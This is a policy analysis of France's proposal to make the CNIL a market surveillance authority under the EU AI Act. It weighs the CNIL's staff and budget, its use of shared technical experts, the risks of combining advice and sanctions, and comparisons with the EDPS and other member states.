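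On 25 November 2026, the economy minister presented a new Ddadue bill to the Council of Ministers, according to the Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026* (2026). The bill has 52 articles, and actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l'avenir incertain* lists the AI Act among its subjects, alongside foreign investment and environmental crime. The official file at Vie publique showed no parliamentary stage when the bill was presented. The first bill was still pending, so the government's decision to include the AI Act in a second one suggests that it no longer counted on the first to settle the matter.

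In early December 2026, the CNIL was not yet a market surveillance authority under the AI Act, and the September 2025 scheme remained a proposal that Parliament could change. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027, so even if Parliament acted immediately, the CNIL would have less than a year to prepare. The presidential election in spring 2027 will also take up much of the political calendar.

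## Whether a data protection authority can do this work

The CNIL already guides, inspects and punishes organisations under the GDPR, but Marie-Laure Denis wrote in its annual report of May 2026 that market surveillance places it "dans un rôle différent" (in a different role). On 17 December 2025, she had described that role to the National Assembly's law committee as a form of regulation by product, like the regulation of medicines or toys (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 24*, 2025). Opponents of the CNIL's bid can use this to argue that its experience in protecting rights may not equip it to check products.

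### Lawful processing and reliable products

Camera software that France tried out at the 2024 Olympic Games shows that a system can comply with data protection rules and still be unreliable. It analysed live video and alerted security staff to events such as a person falling or carrying a weapon, without recognising faces. The CNIL inspected the interior ministry and transport operators that used it and found no breach, as they had kept to the purposes the law allowed and deleted the data. Yet Denis told the same Assemblée nationale committee that false-positive rates reached 50 to 70% for weapons and falls. The software was more reliable at detecting people in closed areas and vehicles going the wrong way.

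The processing was lawful, but the software did some of its tasks badly. The CNIL's inspectors had looked at what particular organisations did with images of people. A market surveillance authority would have started with the supplier, asking how it had measured the error rates and on what footage, whether it had told buyers about those rates, and whether an operator could realistically recognise a false alert. This software may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk list because it did not identify anyone, but an authority would have to ask the provider of any high-risk system the same questions.

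Supervision under the AI Act also differs from GDPR supervision in its timing. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements. Most providers of Annex III systems make this assessment themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that tracks the Act, notes that providers need an outside body only for certain biometric systems and some Annex I products. A market surveillance inspector may therefore be the first outsider to examine a hiring tool. After the sale, the provider must keep monitoring the tool and report serious incidents, and the authority must keep up with new versions. A GDPR inquiry, by contrast, usually ends when one organisation has complied or paid a fine.

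The methods differ, but any other supervisor would have gaps too, and the CNIL has begun to address its own. In 2025 it set up an internal working group, which draws on the experience of existing market surveillance authorities and works with the other regulators the government is considering. The CNIL also takes part in PANAME, a partnership for auditing the confidentiality of AI models. A data protection authority seems able to do all of the new work if it has enough people and time.

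### Staff, money and complaints

In 2025 the CNIL had 303 staff and a budget of €30.2 million, of which €26 million went on pay. Its AI department, created in 2023, has six people, and Denis wrote that it would need reinforcement. The six can draw on colleagues in their own technology directorate, which has about 33 people, and in the directorate for inspections and sanctions, which has about 55. But all of them already have work to do. The CNIL carried out 323 inspections in 2025 and received a record 20,150 complaints, about 2,000 more than it dealt with. Complaints have nearly tripled from about 7,000 a year before the GDPR took effect in 2018, while staff numbers have grown by about half since 2017.

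That growth in staff has stopped. The government's multi-year plan had provided for ten new posts in 2025, but the CNIL got six. Three went to complaints and inspections, two to the secretary-general's office, one to public information and none to AI. In 2026 it got no new posts, although it had cited the AI Act among its reasons for needing them. It also has little money for testing equipment, because fixed costs take up most of its €4.2 million operating budget and leave about €500,000 for new projects.

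At the December 2025 hearing, Denis said that if Parliament appointed the CNIL, it would have to regulate whole sectors, develop a doctrine on the proper use of AI in each, and inspect and punish bad practice. She worried that it could not fully meet expectations without more resources. Guillaume Kasbarian, a member of the committee, asked how the CNIL would carry out the role in practice. Denis pointed to the AI department's expertise and to the help it had given the suppliers of the Olympic software, but gave no estimate of the staff required.

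Denis appeared before another committee on 15 April 2026, as part of an inquiry into France's digital dependence. The hearing was not about the AI Act, but her figures are relevant to it. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2026), she said the CNIL had three to four times fewer staff than its British and German counterparts, for roughly the same remit. Complaints in the first three months of 2026 were 75% higher than a year earlier, and she could not explain why. The CNIL's published numbers support her, though the head of any authority has an interest in stressing staff shortages.

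A staff shortage would probably affect AI Act work first. The GDPR obliges the CNIL to handle the complaints it receives, while a market surveillance authority largely chooses which products to check. If complaints keep rising and staff numbers do not, inspections that no complaint has prompted, such as a check on a hiring tool, will be the easiest work to postpone.

### What ANSSI and PEReN could add

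Under the French scheme, the supervisors would share a pool of technical experts from ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and PEReN, a state centre of expertise for digital regulation. According to *EU AI Act Implementation*, the pool is meant to give every authority the same access to specialists, who are scarce and whom an authority with a small budget may not be able to attract. The CNIL has already worked with PEReN on deepfakes.

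For a hiring tool, these experts could try to reproduce the provider's error rates, test how easily an outsider could tamper with the system, or read the source code once the CNIL had obtained it. Doing this centrally makes sense, since seventeen authorities would otherwise compete for the same engineers.

The CNIL would still have to choose the tool, decide what to test and judge the result. Suppose PEReN found that the software rejected women slightly more often than men with similar CVs. Whether the provider had broken the Act would depend on what it had known and documented, and what it could reasonably have corrected. The CNIL's own lawyers and investigators would have to answer those questions, hear the company and write a decision that could survive an appeal. The Act also requires each authority to have enough expert staff permanently available, so borrowed engineers can only supplement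 them. Those engineers may also be in short supply in December 2027, when the duties for all Annex III systems begin on the same day.

Independence is also a difficulty. ANSSI and PEReN both belong to the government, so if the CNIL relied on them to test police software, the state's engineers would be checking the state's own tools. The CNIL would still make the final decision, and there is no particular reason to expect the engineers to distort their results. But the Act requires an independent supervisor for policing and border control, and that supervisor should be able to run or commission its own tests in those areas.

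### Advising and punishing under two laws

A company that asks the CNIL for advice on a hiring tool may reveal weaknesses that the CNIL could later fine it for, under the GDPR, the AI Act or both. The CNIL already both advises and penalises organisations. In 2025 it answered 1,351 requests for advice and imposed 83 sanctions. At the Olympics it advised the suppliers of the camera software and inspected the organisations that used it.

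The AI Act would add certification to the CNIL's work. As the market surveillance authority, the CNIL would carry out any outside assessment of certain biometric systems intended for police or immigration authorities before they come into use. If it approved such a system and later found it defective, it would have to criticise its own decision.

The CNIL's one safeguard against this conflict of roles is that a six-member panel with its own president imposes its sanctions. Denis told the April Assemblée nationale hearing that she refers the more serious cases to this panel but does not sit on it. If Parliament also let the panel impose fines under the AI Act, the person bringing a case would still not judge it. But this arrangement does not stop information passing from advisers to inspectors, or from an AI Act file to a GDPR file.

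The EDPS supervises both data protection and AI in the EU's own institutions, and has chosen to keep the two functions separate. Its summary of its 2025 annual report describes a "stricte séparation fonctionnelle" (strict functional separation) between them. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, Wiewiórowski (2026), the head of the EDPS, told members of the European Parliament that it had created an AI Act unit organisationally independent of its data protection staff. He moved officers there from other units and recruited new ones, with the Parliament's help in the budget procedure.

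The separation was not yet complete when he spoke in March 2026. The EDPS was considering changes to its rules of procedure to settle how the two sides should cooperate, including when one could see the other's confidential information. It had also put itself, in its data protection role, on its list of fundamental-rights authorities. Its data protection staff may therefore have to ask their AI Act colleagues for documents much as an outside body would. The separation does not address certification, where the EDPS has to assess some biometric systems that it will later supervise.

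Denis announced no such separation at either hearing, and the organisation chart in the CNIL's annual report shows an AI department within the technology directorate but no distinct AI Act unit. The CNIL's stated preparations lean towards bringing the two laws together, since it wants a coherent and predictable doctrine on how they fit. This is consistent with its European counterparts' argument in 2024 that a single authority would spare companies contradictory decisions.

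The EDPS's model weakens that argument. The more strictly an authority separates its two roles, the less it gains from having both. If the CNIL's AI Act staff could not freely share a provider's documents with their GDPR colleagues, a company might have to explain the same tool twice to the same institution. Without any barrier, companies may be less candid when they seek advice. A workable compromise would be for the two teams to share legal interpretations freely but restrict access to case files, with written rules on when a file may be shared. One authority would also find it easier than two to keep the total penalty proportionate if a company broke both laws.

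### What other governments decided

In July 2025 Pinto found plans for 14 member states. Nine of the plans made the data protection authority a market surveillance authority, and five (those for the Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Lithuania and Poland) did not. Two of the 14 were unofficial: a German working document and a proposal from a minor Bulgarian party. France, Malta, the Netherlands and Slovakia, which Pinto did not count, have since appointed or proposed their data protection authorities. In total, about a dozen of the 27 governments have chosen or proposed their data protection authority for the role, some in plans that were not yet law.

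The size of the role varies widely. The table shows the position in June 2026, based mainly on the Future of Life Institute's survey. The entry for Ireland also draws on Euronews (2025).

| Country | Role of the data protection authority | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | Main market surveillance authority and single point of contact | Proposed |
| France | Most Annex III areas | Proposed |
| Netherlands | One of ten authorities; coordinates them jointly with the digital infrastructure inspectorate | Proposed |
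| Slovakia | Supervises some sectors, as does the justice ministry | Proposed |
| Denmark | One of three authorities, with the digital government agency and the court administration | Law |
| Malta | Second authority, behind the digital innovation authority | Designated |
| Ireland | One of 15 authorities | Law |
| Germany | None; the Federal Network Agency supervises | Proposed |
| Italy | None; the cybersecurity agency supervises | Law |

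Among these countries, only Luxembourg relies on its data protection authority more than France does. Most of the others that chose their data protection authority treat it as one of several specialists.

In a joint statement that Pinto quotes, Germany's data protection authorities said that a draft of the German law left them out because they "focus primarily on the protection of fundamental rights", and presented their exclusion as a way to remove barriers to innovation. They called the plan a "massive weakening of fundamental rights". The draft's reasoning makes some sense for AI in a power plant but little for a hiring tool, which the Act treats as high-risk largely because it can harm people's rights. Germany also has a practical reason that France lacks, since its authorities are divided between the federation and the states, which makes uniform supervision harder.

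EU legislators made the opposite choice for the EU's own institutions and appointed the EDPS. Wiewiórowski said that many early commentators took this as a model for national governments, but that governments chose differently, mainly because of the scope of the market their authorities would have to supervise. The EDPS supervises a limited group of public bodies that it already knows, while a national authority has to deal with any company that sells a high-risk system in its country.

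The EDPS's experience is still relevant to France because the EDPS found most of the EU institutions' potentially high-risk AI in security and justice and in employment, where the CNIL would also have much of its work. But the EDPS is still finding out what it can manage. In March 2026 it was running a pilot scheme in which EU institutions test AI systems under its guidance, partly to learn whether it had the staff and technical capacity to offer a permanent one.
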